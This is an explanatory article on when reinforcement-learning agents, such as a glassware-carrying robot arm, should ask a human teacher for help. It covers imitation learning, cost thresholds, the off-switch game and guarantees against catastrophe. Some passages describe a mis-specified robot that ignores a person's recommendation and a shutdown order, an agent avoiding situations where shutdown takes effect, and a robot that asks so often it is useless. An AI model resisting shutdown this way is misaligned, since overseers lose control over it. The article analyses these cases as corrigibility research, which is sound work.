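# When a learning agent should ask a human for help in risky situations

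## Learning agents, human teachers and who starts an intervention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program can act on its own or stop and ask a person what to do. This choice matters little in a video game, where a failed attempt only means restarting the game. It matters more for a robot, a car or a program that operates someone's computer, because some of their mistakes do irreversible damage. A program that asked at every step would be safe but would save the person little work, so its designer has to decide when it should ask.

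The *agent* is the system that learns and acts. The *teacher* is the person, or in some experiments a trained program, who can advise the agent or take over. Papers also call the teacher an expert, mentor, advisor or supervisor. An *intervention* occurs when the teacher blocks, replaces or advises on the agent's action, and a *request* is an intervention that the agent starts. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) places human involvement in four phases of a system's life: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. An agent can make requests during both learning and deployment.

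### An arm that moves glassware

For example, a robot arm might carry glassware from a table to a shelf. Each piece it sets down safely is worth $1, a dropped mug costs the owner $20, and a dropped vase costs $500.

The *state* is the part of the situation that matters for the next move, such as where the gripper is, what it holds and what is already on the shelf. An *action* is a move the arm can make, such as a quick swing or a slow carry. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action, here +1, −20 or −500. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the arm shelves two mugs and then drops a vase, the return is 1 + 0.9 − 405, or about −403.

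Two further quantities predict the return, and Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the standard definitions. The *value function* V(s) is the return to expect from state s under the current policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

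Here R is the expected immediate reward, P is the probability that the action leads to next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Suppose the arm is on its last piece, so there are no later rewards to count, and that a quick swing drops the piece 2% of the time and a slow carry 0.1% of the time. With a vase in the gripper, the quick swing has a Q-value of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 500, or −$9.02, and the slow carry has one of +$0.50. With a mug, the Q-values are +$0.58 for the quick swing and +$0.98 for the slow carry. The slow carry is better in both states, but choosing the quick swing instead costs an average of 40 cents with the mug and $9.52 with the vase. If the arm picked between the two at random, the value V of holding a vase would be −$4.26.

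The arm does not start with these numbers. It has to estimate them from what happens, so it can discover a failure only by causing one. Trial and error is slowest to find rare, expensive failures. In Q-learning, a common method, each attempt moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the observed result. With α at 0.1 and a starting estimate of zero, a single smashed vase lowers the estimate for the quick swing to −$50. But the swing succeeds 49 times in 50, so the arm has about a 55% chance of making its first thirty swings without a drop. Its estimate would then be +$0.96, although the swing's true value is −$9.02.

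Exploration adds to the damage. An agent that always took the action it currently rated highest might never discover a better one, so designers usually make it take a random action now and then, as Torrey and Taylor (2013) explain in *Teaching on a Budget*. At the very start, nearly all its actions are random. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, give this as the reason for long training times, and recall their earlier experiment in simulated soccer, in which three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of learning. Exploration can also damage a physical robot, as Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020) note in *Agents Teaching Agents*.

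### Learning by imitation, and why the teacher must see the agent's own mistakes

A teacher can spare the agent some of this by showing it what to do. In *imitation learning*, the agent learns to reproduce the teacher's actions instead of searching for reward. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the agent is trained on recordings of the teacher to predict the teacher's action in each state. A good teacher rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. Once the agent makes a small error, it is in a state the teacher never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

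Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify the effect. An agent that errs with probability ε on the states the teacher visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. With a 1% error rate, a carry of 100 steps would ideally involve one mistake, but the bound allows 100, one at every step.

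Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher first demonstrates the task, and the agent trains on the recorded demonstrations. The agent then performs the task itself, and the teacher labels each state it reached with the action the teacher would have taken there. The agent retrains on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, since the laps were nearly all alike, but the DAgger agent stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

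DAgger also has a better bound, in which mistakes grow in proportion to T, but the bound includes a factor u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small. If nobody can recover, as when glassware breaks, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. The racing game made recovery easy by putting a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

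### Who watches and who asks

DAgger leaves the half-trained agent in control while the teacher supplies labels, so the agent can drop the vase before it learns how the teacher would have held it. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the agent drives only until the human expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The system records training data only while the expert is driving. The test car had to weave between simulated parked vehicles, and the expert took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button.

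In this *human-gated* arrangement, the teacher watches and decides when to intervene. In simulation, the resulting policy learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human labels got worse because the driver's steering no longer had its usual effect on the car.

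When the human starts the intervention, they have to watch the robot constantly. Kelly and colleagues rule their method out where the expert cannot recognise danger and react in time. Handling glassware is close to that limit. A mug that slips at table height reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so the expert has to notice a poor grip and take over before the mug slips. One person watching ten arms would notice few of those grips.

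In the *agent-gated* arrangement, which robotics papers call robot-gated, the agent decides when to ask. It computes a measure of its own uncertainty or of the danger ahead, and asks for help when that measure crosses a threshold. The measure and threshold together form the *trigger*. The teacher can do other work between requests but must be ready to stop, make sense of a scene they have not been following, and help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) expresses this burden as C × (L + I), where C is the number of switches to human control, L is the delay each switch causes, and I is the number of actions the human then takes. The formula leaves out time spent watching the agent, which is reasonable for an agent-gated system but would badly understate the teacher's burden in a human-gated one.

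If a person isn't watching all the time, the agent has to judge when it needs help. The human-gated arm doesn't need to know its own limits, but the agent-gated arm is only as safe as the trigger that makes it ask. The thirty lucky swings above show how an agent can be wrong about an action without any sign of it in its estimates. The agent must also be able to wait for the answer. An arm holding a vase can usually stay still while it waits, but a car at speed can't stop instantly to ask.

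Researchers still organise the field around these two arrangements. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) aims to end continuous monitoring by having the robot imitate people's decisions about when to step in. *BlenDAgger* (2026) sorts earlier methods into the same two groups but departs from both by blending the person's corrections with the agent's actions, so that control never switches outright. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats requests by the robot and takeovers by the human as different trade-offs between coverage, safety and the expert's effort.

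### Where the asking agent came from

Najar and Chetouani trace the idea of a machine that takes advice to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959. The idea of a learner that asks for help is usually credited to Clouse's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). Clouse's agent compared the Q-values of its possible actions and asked for help when they were close, which it treated as a sign of uncertainty about which to choose. Confidence-based autonomy, a later robotics method, likewise had the agent ask for a demonstration when it was uncertain.

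In Torrey and Taylor's student-teacher framework, the teacher starts the intervention instead of the learner. A trained program watches the learner and can give advice only a limited number of times. Torrey and Taylor used Clouse's gap but computed it from the teacher's Q-values, and they treated a *large* gap as the reason to give advice, because the choice then matters. Once the arm's Q-values are accurate, the gap is 40 cents for the mug and $9.52 for the vase. With a threshold of $1, Clouse's rule would have the arm ask about the mug but not about the vase, even though the choice matters more for the vase.

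*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared teacher-started and learner-started advice in the game Pac-Man. Under the best rule, the teacher watched every move and corrected the learner only when the state was important and the learner was about to choose wrongly. After 200 games of training, the average score was 3,056 under this rule and 2,688 under the next best. The other teacher-started rules did not differ significantly from the learner-started ones, so the advantage came from seeing the intended mistake and knowing that it mattered, rather than from watching alone. Amir and colleagues then combined the approaches by having the learner ask for attention and the teacher decide whether to give advice. This produced similar learning gains with less of the teacher's attention. The teacher was always a program, whose attention could not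 lapse, and the study measured points scored rather than harm avoided.

Da Silva and colleagues later set out the steps of the agent-gated sequence. The learner acts and decides when to send a query and what to include in it. The teacher then judges whether an answer is worthwhile and composes one, and the learner updates its knowledge. In the teacher-driven version there is no query, so the teacher has to infer from the learner's behaviour when it needs help. In 2021, Taylor and colleagues still considered it unclear when each version works better, since the learner may be better at recognising its own confusion while the teacher may understand the task better.

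### Missed and false requests

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for help can fail to ask when it should (a *missed request*) or ask when it would have acted well alone (a *false request*).

| | The arm asks | The arm acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone, it would have acted well** | False request: the teacher loses some time | No help needed |
| **Alone, it would have acted badly** | Useful request | Missed request: a $20 or $500 piece is at risk |

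Whether the piece broke does not show whether the arm should have asked for help. A quick swing with a vase is a bad action even though the vase survives 98% of the time, so an arm that makes one without asking has missed a request each time. False requests are also hard to count because once the teacher takes over, nobody sees what the arm would have done. In human-gated systems, the person makes the same kinds of error by taking over too late or too readily.

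### What a request is for

Sometimes the agent needs a safe action immediately. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot whose engineers may have to stop it from destroying valuable goods, and uses a small grid with lava pits to describe how a human can intervene. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and sends it the penalty it would have received, −200 or worse, so it learns to avoid the lava without falling in. The human starts this intervention, but an agent that asked before stepping could receive the same protection.

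An agent can also ask for help to collect training data. The risk in the current task then hardly matters, and the agent should ask where an answer will improve many later decisions. An arm that meets an unfamiliar shape of mug has good reason to ask on these grounds, even with only $20 at stake, though a trigger built for safety could ignore the mug. Unfamiliarity alone is a poor guide to safety. Hoque and colleagues point to "bottlenecks", places the robot has seen many times but where the task tolerates little error, such as bringing a utensil close to a person's mouth. Sliding a vase into a narrow gap on a well-known shelf is another example, and a trigger built to gather data could fail to ask for help there.

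The remaining purpose is rescue from an *irreversible state*, a situation the agent cannot leave without outside help. Ross and colleagues saw a mild form of this in Super Mario Bros., where the cloned agent often got stuck against an obstacle. Its teacher, a planning program, had always jumped from further back, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free. DAgger agents eventually learned to escape because they encountered the situation in training. Letting the teacher make some of the moves in the early rounds slightly lengthened the average run, from 2,980 to 3,030 units on stages of about 4,250, possibly because the teacher freed Mario, which produced more varied data.

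A robot arm stuck behind a shelf can ask for help after it gets stuck, because it loses only time while it waits for someone to free it. To prevent a *catastrophe*, an irreparable outcome that people have ruled out in advance, a robot must ask early enough for help to arrive before the damage happens. For example, if a vase's owner has decided that it must never be smashed, the robot needs to ask while the vase is still in its gripper.

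## Working out when a request is worth its cost

A request takes up the teacher's time whether or not it saves anything, so a designer has to compare the average loss with and without it. Let L be the loss if things go wrong, p the chance of that loss if the agent acts alone, q the chance of it if the teacher decides, and c the cost of asking. Acting alone costs pL on average and asking costs c + qL, so asking is cheaper when

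p > q + c/L

Suppose a request costs $2 of the owner's time, and pieces break 1% of the time when the owner decides how to move them. For the $500 vase, c/L is 0.4%, so the arm should ask when its own chance of dropping the vase is above 1.4%. For a $20 mug, c/L is 10% and the threshold is 11%. The quick swing fails 2% of the time, which is between the two thresholds. It loses an average of $10 with the vase, compared with $7 for asking, and 40 cents with the mug, compared with $2.20 for asking. p is the chance of failure for the action the agent would actually take, so an arm that has learned to carry vases slowly and drops only 0.1% of them has no reason to ask.

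A less reliable owner raises both thresholds.

| | Owner errs 1% of the time | Owner errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Vase ($500)** | Ask above 1.4% | Ask above 10.4% |
| **Mug ($20)** | Ask above 11% | Ask above 20% |

With the careless owner, the arm should make even the quick swing unaided, because asking would raise the average loss from $10 to $52.

A single confidence threshold can't suit all these cases. Suppose the arm asks whenever it is less than 95% sure of success, and the owner is the careful one. The arm asks when it has a 6% chance of dropping a mug, even though asking costs $2.20 on average and avoids an average loss of only $1.20. It doesn't ask when it has a 4% chance of dropping the vase, so it loses $20 on average when asking would have cost $7. Requiring 98.6% confidence would correct the decision about the vase, but the arm would then ask about far too many mugs.

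The rule works well only if its inputs are accurate. An agent's stated confidence may not match its failure rate, teachers vary in reliability, and c rises when one person has many requests to answer. A language-model agent could revise p after each step of a task and hand over to a human once p crosses the threshold.

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) describes a robot learner that uses this kind of comparison instead of the hand-tuned uncertainty thresholds of earlier systems. Before each attempt, the system estimates its chance of success from recent results in similar situations. It then acts alone or requests a demonstration, whichever should take less human time. The experiments assumed that the human never fails (q = 0). In one experiment, the robot made 1,200 attempts to push a simulated block along a table, and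 each demonstration counted as 1 unit of human time. The average number of demonstrations rose from 281 to 332 to 421 as the time counted for each failure rose from 3 to 5 to 7 units.

At a failure cost of 5, the new method's total cost averaged 820, against 959 for a robot that took 300 demonstrations at the start and then worked alone. The advantage disappeared in an easier simulated navigation task, where the total cost was 349 with 130 demonstrations at the start and 358 with the best version of the new method. A real robot driving through a partly closed door had a lower total cost with the new method, 442 against 517, but each method had only one run.

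When this system's estimate is uncertain, it subtracts a margin from the predicted chance of failure so that the robot tries unfamiliar tasks and learns from them. That is reasonable when recovering from a failure takes only a few minutes, but it would be dangerous with a vase. Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance of dropping it, give or take one percentage point. Subtracting the margin gives zero, so the robot goes ahead, whereas it would ask for help if the margin were added to give 2%.

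### Waiting for an answer, and learning from it

The *value of information* is how much learning something before making a decision improves that decision on average. Taylor and colleagues propose estimating it to decide when an agent should ask. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that Good's theorem assumes learning leaves the agent's options unchanged. But a physical agent often loses options while it waits. If a poorly gripped vase has a 3% chance of slipping before the owner answers, the threshold for asking rises from 1.4% to about 4.4%.

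The agent can also wait to ask until it sees signs of trouble. Suppose one lift in twenty starts to slip, the other lifts are safe, and the owner can save half of the slipping pieces. Asking before every lift costs $7 for a vase and $2.20 for a mug, as before. Asking only after a slip begins costs $12.60 for a vase and 60 cents for a mug. So the arm should ask before it lifts a vase, but it can wait for a slip when it lifts a mug.

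If an answer is also expected to save an amount F on later pieces, the threshold falls to q + (c − F)/L. Suppose the arm has an 8% chance of dropping an unfamiliar mug, which is below the 11% threshold. If a demonstration would cut that chance to 3% for the next ten mugs of the same shape, it would save $10, so the $2 request is worthwhile however small the risk to this mug. F should exclude savings from anything the arm would have learned just as well by trying alone.

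Rigter and colleagues found some support for choosing requests this way. They limited the robot to 120 demonstrations and compared taking them all at the start with asking for them where it was likely to fail. The robot did better early on when it took them all at the start, but it reached a high success rate sooner when it asked selectively.

### When the agent is unsure what the person wants

The arm is told how bad each outcome is, but a household robot often won't know how much a person would mind a particular outcome. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this uncertainty can itself give a robot a reason to ask. In the game, a robot considers an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it and aims to make the outcome as good as possible for the person. The robot can act immediately,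 switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person lets the action proceed only if U is positive, so waiting for the person's decision is worth the average of max(U, 0). If the robot doesn't ask, it can get only the larger of U's average and zero. Waiting is never worse than this, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

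Neth works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that Alice would want the hotel and puts the range at −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

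Alice may also answer wrongly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the value of asking for any pattern of human error. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, it is

P(good) × (1 − ε) × average gain − P(bad) × ε × average loss

For the confident Rob this comes to 40.5 − 41ε, so booking without asking is better once Alice errs more than about 1.2% of the time. For the less confident Rob it is 18 − 26ε, and asking remains better until she errs about 31% of the time. Nearly all of the confident Rob's loss comes from Alice rejecting hotels she would have liked. The glassware rule counts only breakages, so it leaves these mistakes out. A designer concerned mainly with harm might accept quite a few mistaken refusals.

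Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is σ²k − |μ|C. Here k measures how strongly the person's approval depends on U, and C is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. If their decisions have nothing to do with U, k is zero and waiting can't help. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Making the robot artificially unsure would increase its incentive to wait but also make it less useful.

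The game also assumes that asking doesn't reduce Alice's payoff. If each question reduced it by 1 unit, the confident Rob would book without asking even if she never erred. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks, before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, whether it should shut down. The robot would almost never do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless.

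Another assumption is that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always waits for approval, the best average payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code immediately and asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer. But always waiting is again an optimal policy if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, so what a request contains can matter as much as when the agent sends it.

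The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that a robot with mistaken beliefs may see no reason to wait. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot counts the −50 as a large gain. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, and ignores an instruction to shut down. The large loss occurs in 5% of games, enough to make the average result negative whatever the person does.

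Gleave replies that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, and that an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain is better than one that always asks. Freedman and Gleave add that when their modified agents fail to defer, they typically pause or act cautiously and are unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. This is somewhat reassuring about repeated or burdensome questions, but Carey's faulty robot does carry out the rejected plan. Neth also points out that the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and that specifying the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Uncertainty gives a robot good reason to ask in ordinary cases, but it offers little protection when the robot is confident and wrong.

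### Losses that people will not price

Carey's alternative is to program the robot to obey a shutdown instruction whatever it believes. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the recommendation. This earns 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. The protection fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the instruction takes effect, so a hard rule also has to cover ways of avoiding that situation.

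Hard rules are also useful when people can't agree on how much a loss would cost. As L grows, c/L approaches zero and the threshold approaches q, so the cost of asking stops mattering and the agent should ask whenever the teacher is safer. For less extreme losses, the decision can depend on the size of the loss. If the arm has a 1.2% chance of dropping a vase, it should act alone if the vase is worth $500 and ask if it is worth $5,000. Two siblings who disagree about the value of an inherited vase could still agree that the arm must never lift it without permission.

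A hard rule applies even when the arm would be safer alone. If the arm drops 0.1% of vases and the owner drops 1%, handing over a $500 vase costs $7 on average instead of 50 cents. Requiring the owner's approval instead avoids much of this problem, because the arm still carries the vase. A loss then occurs only if the arm's plan is bad and the owner fails to reject it. The owner still has to spend time on each request and may turn down good plans.

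There are also options between an average price and a hard rule. Rigter (2023) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that passengers would find little reassurance in a car that *typically* avoids crashes. One risk-averse measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For the arm with a 1.2% chance of dropping the $500 vase, the average loss is $6 if it acts alone and $7 if it asks for help. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, the average loss is $120 if it acts alone and $102 if it asks, so an arm using this measure asks.

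A robust method instead plans for the worst plausible model of the world. If the arm's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, the method assumes 4%. Rigter warns that this can worsen performance in the vast majority of cases to guard against a very unlikely one. Risk aversion doesn't always lead an agent to ask more questions. Neth notes that some risk-averse agents refuse even free information, because they give extra weight to the chance that it will mislead them.

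*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) turns hard rules into a strict ranking of goals. Deferring to people and preserving access to the off switch are two of the four safety goals that rank above the task reward, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for violating them. If the agent learns these goals imperfectly, it can still violate them, but the framework puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

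## What asking for help can guarantee

To decide whether to ask for help, an agent needs p, the chance that it fails if it acts alone. It can estimate p for an action it has taken many times. It has no results for an action it has never tried, and if the worst outcome is permanent, it can't safely try the action to find out. Several mathematical papers analyze what an agent can guarantee in this position. It can guarantee very little without outside help. Being able to ask a teacher lets it guarantee much more, but only under assumptions that real systems rarely meet in full.

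### Heaven or Hell

Marcus Hutter described the difficulty in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. An agent starts by choosing between two outputs, 0 and 1. In one possible world, 0 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and 1 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In another, the outputs are swapped. The agent sees nothing beforehand that differs between the two worlds, so either choice leads to hell in one of them. Better reasoning can't help, because the agent's data contain no evidence of which world it is in. Long experience with a third, mediocre action wouldn't help either, since it provides no evidence about the other two.

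Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can undo any mistake. Some results assume that it can get from any state to any other, and others assume that it returns to the start after each attempt. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies environments where some states can't be reached from others, which it calls multichain. In one example, a machine descends a slope too steep to climb back up. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state that permanently lowers the achievable reward a *trap*. Algorithms with the usual guarantees explore at random, so in sufficiently general environments they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

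In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved more broadly that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate is eventually either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer bring about its own destruction. This happens because the agent has to keep trying everything. The proof assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever. "Optimally" here means as well as possible from the agent's current position, so an agent trapped where no action earns any reward still meets the standard. They instead propose an agent that leaves exploration to a teacher, and does so more often when it expects to learn more.

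### Small risks over a long run

A risk that looks negligible at one step can be serious over a whole run. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps. To have a 99% chance over the same run, it would need to reduce the risk at each step to about one in a million.

The usual standard in learning theory is too weak here, because it requires only that the average loss per step approach zero as the run gets longer. Suppose the risk per step is 1/√T for a run of T steps. The average risk approaches zero as T grows, but over 10,000 steps the agent faces a 1% risk 10,000 times and is practically certain to fail. If the risk per step is 1/T, the chance of survival is about 37% however long the run is. The risk per step must fall faster than 1/T for longer runs to be safer overall.

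### A guarantee against catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, adopt this stricter standard. At each step the agent sees a situation x and either takes an action y or asks the teacher. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run:

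μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The agent's *regret* is the teacher's product minus its own. If the teacher would avoid catastrophe for the whole run 99% of the time and the agent 96% of the time, the regret is 0.03. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the actions the teacher shows it.

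For an answer about one vase to be useful for the next, there has to be some connection between them. Plaut and colleagues supply it with an assumption called *local generalization*:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the teacher's action in situation x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations described as lists of n numbers, and L is a constant. The left side is the change in safety when the agent uses the action the teacher showed it in x′ in situation x instead. Suppose height is the only number that matters and L is 0.005 per centimetre. If the owner has shown the arm how to grip a 30 cm vase, using that grip on a 32 cm vase lowers the chance of safety by at most one percentage point. The agent only needs to measure how far it is from the nearest situation in which it has had an answer. It doesn't need to know L or which numbers describe the situation.

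### When a few requests are not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent's requests for help become rarer as runs get longer, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its teacher never causes one.

The proof places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle of the section and zero at the borders, so the safe action in one section provides no clue to the safe action in the next. Suppose L is 1, there are 30,000 sections, and the agent makes 1,000 requests in a million steps. It has no answer for at least 29,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 120,000, but the agent makes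 about 483,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 2%.

The worst case can arise only if the teacher's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*. When there are two actions, it is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible combination of actions matches some policy in the class. Rules of the form "carry slowly if the piece weighs more than w" have a VC dimension of 1, because an agent following such a rule never carries the lighter of two pieces slowly and the heavier one quickly. In the proof above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

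A finite VC dimension is enough for the guarantee if the situations are not too concentrated, meaning that no small range comes up far more often than it would under uniform sampling. Without that condition, an opponent could keep choosing weights in the range where the arm is unsure of the cut-off. The guarantee also holds against such an opponent if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. The weight rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension if weight can take any value in a range. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough by itself.

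The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a finite set of policies that approximates the class and gives them equal weights.
2. At each step it asks the teacher with a fixed probability, however familiar the situation is. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently, and uses one that agrees with the teacher.
3. If it makes no such check, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. In either case, the policy proposes an action.
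4. It measures the distance to the nearest stored situation in which the teacher chose that same action.
5. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks the teacher, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Step 4 counts only situations with the same action. If the owner has carried a very similar vase slowly, carrying this one slowly counts as familiar, but swinging it quickly does not, so the agent asks for help.

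The random checks limit how often the agent departs from the teacher's choice, and the distance threshold limits how much risk each departure can add. With one dimension, a million steps and L equal to 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows about 100 departures that each add at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, or about 1% over the whole run. The agent makes about 100,000 requests, mostly random checks on one step in ten.

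This result requires local generalization. If any departure from the teacher's choice meant certain catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues show it could not do even with a simple class and well-spread situations.

### Earning reward without resets

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing its job, as a robot arm does if it never lifts the vase it might drop. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a single run with irreversible actions while asking for help less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

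The measure compares two runs from the same starting state, one by the teacher and one by the agent. If the teacher goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the measure counts the reward the agent misses at every later step. Comparing their actions only in the states the agent reached would leave out those later losses, because no action in hell would make a difference.

The algorithm again combines random checks with a distance threshold. The proof splits the agent's lost reward into the loss from being in worse states than the teacher would have reached and the loss from acting worse than the teacher would in the agent's own states. Local generalization now also covers the states that actions lead to, so an action copied from a similar state leads to nearly the same next states as the teacher's own choice. A lasting departure from the teacher's path can reduce reward at every remaining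 step, so the total loss can be as much as T + 1 times the bound on irreversible damage. That bound therefore has to shrink as T grows.

The final result has two upper bounds that grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. One is on the expected number of requests and the other is on the total reward lost relative to the teacher. The bound on irreversible damage is a different quantity and shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million steps, without constants and logarithms, these come to:

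| Dimensions (n) | Requests, and also reward lost | Irreversible damage |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| **2** | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| **5** | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| **10** | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With one dimension, the new settings need fewer requests than the 2024 algorithm (32,000 instead of 100,000) but give a weaker bound on catastrophe (3% instead of 1%). With ten dimensions, the agent may ask at more than half of all steps, and the bound on damage is not very reassuring. The run would have to last 10⁸ steps with one dimension, or 10⁴⁴ with ten, for the request bound to fall to 1% of steps.

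The cause is the number of examples needed to cover the space. If the arm needs an answer for every tenth of the range, ten answers are enough when one number describes the situation, but ten billion are needed when ten numbers do. These are worst-case limits, so an agent might ask much less often in an ordinary environment. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly, but say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

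### Agents that compare possible worlds

Two earlier methods use beliefs about the world instead of distances. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the teacher behaves in it. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current belief in it, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the teacher would never take the action the agent is about to take, the agent delegates that step to the teacher.

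Suppose the arm assigns 80% probability to the hypothesis that quick swings are safe and the owner sometimes uses them, and 20% to the hypothesis that quick swings break vases and the owner never uses them. The arm leaves the next vase to the owner. If the owner swings it quickly, the arm can rule out the second hypothesis. If the owner carries it slowly, the first hypothesis becomes a little less likely. The arm drops hypotheses once they become improbable enough, so it still takes some small risks.

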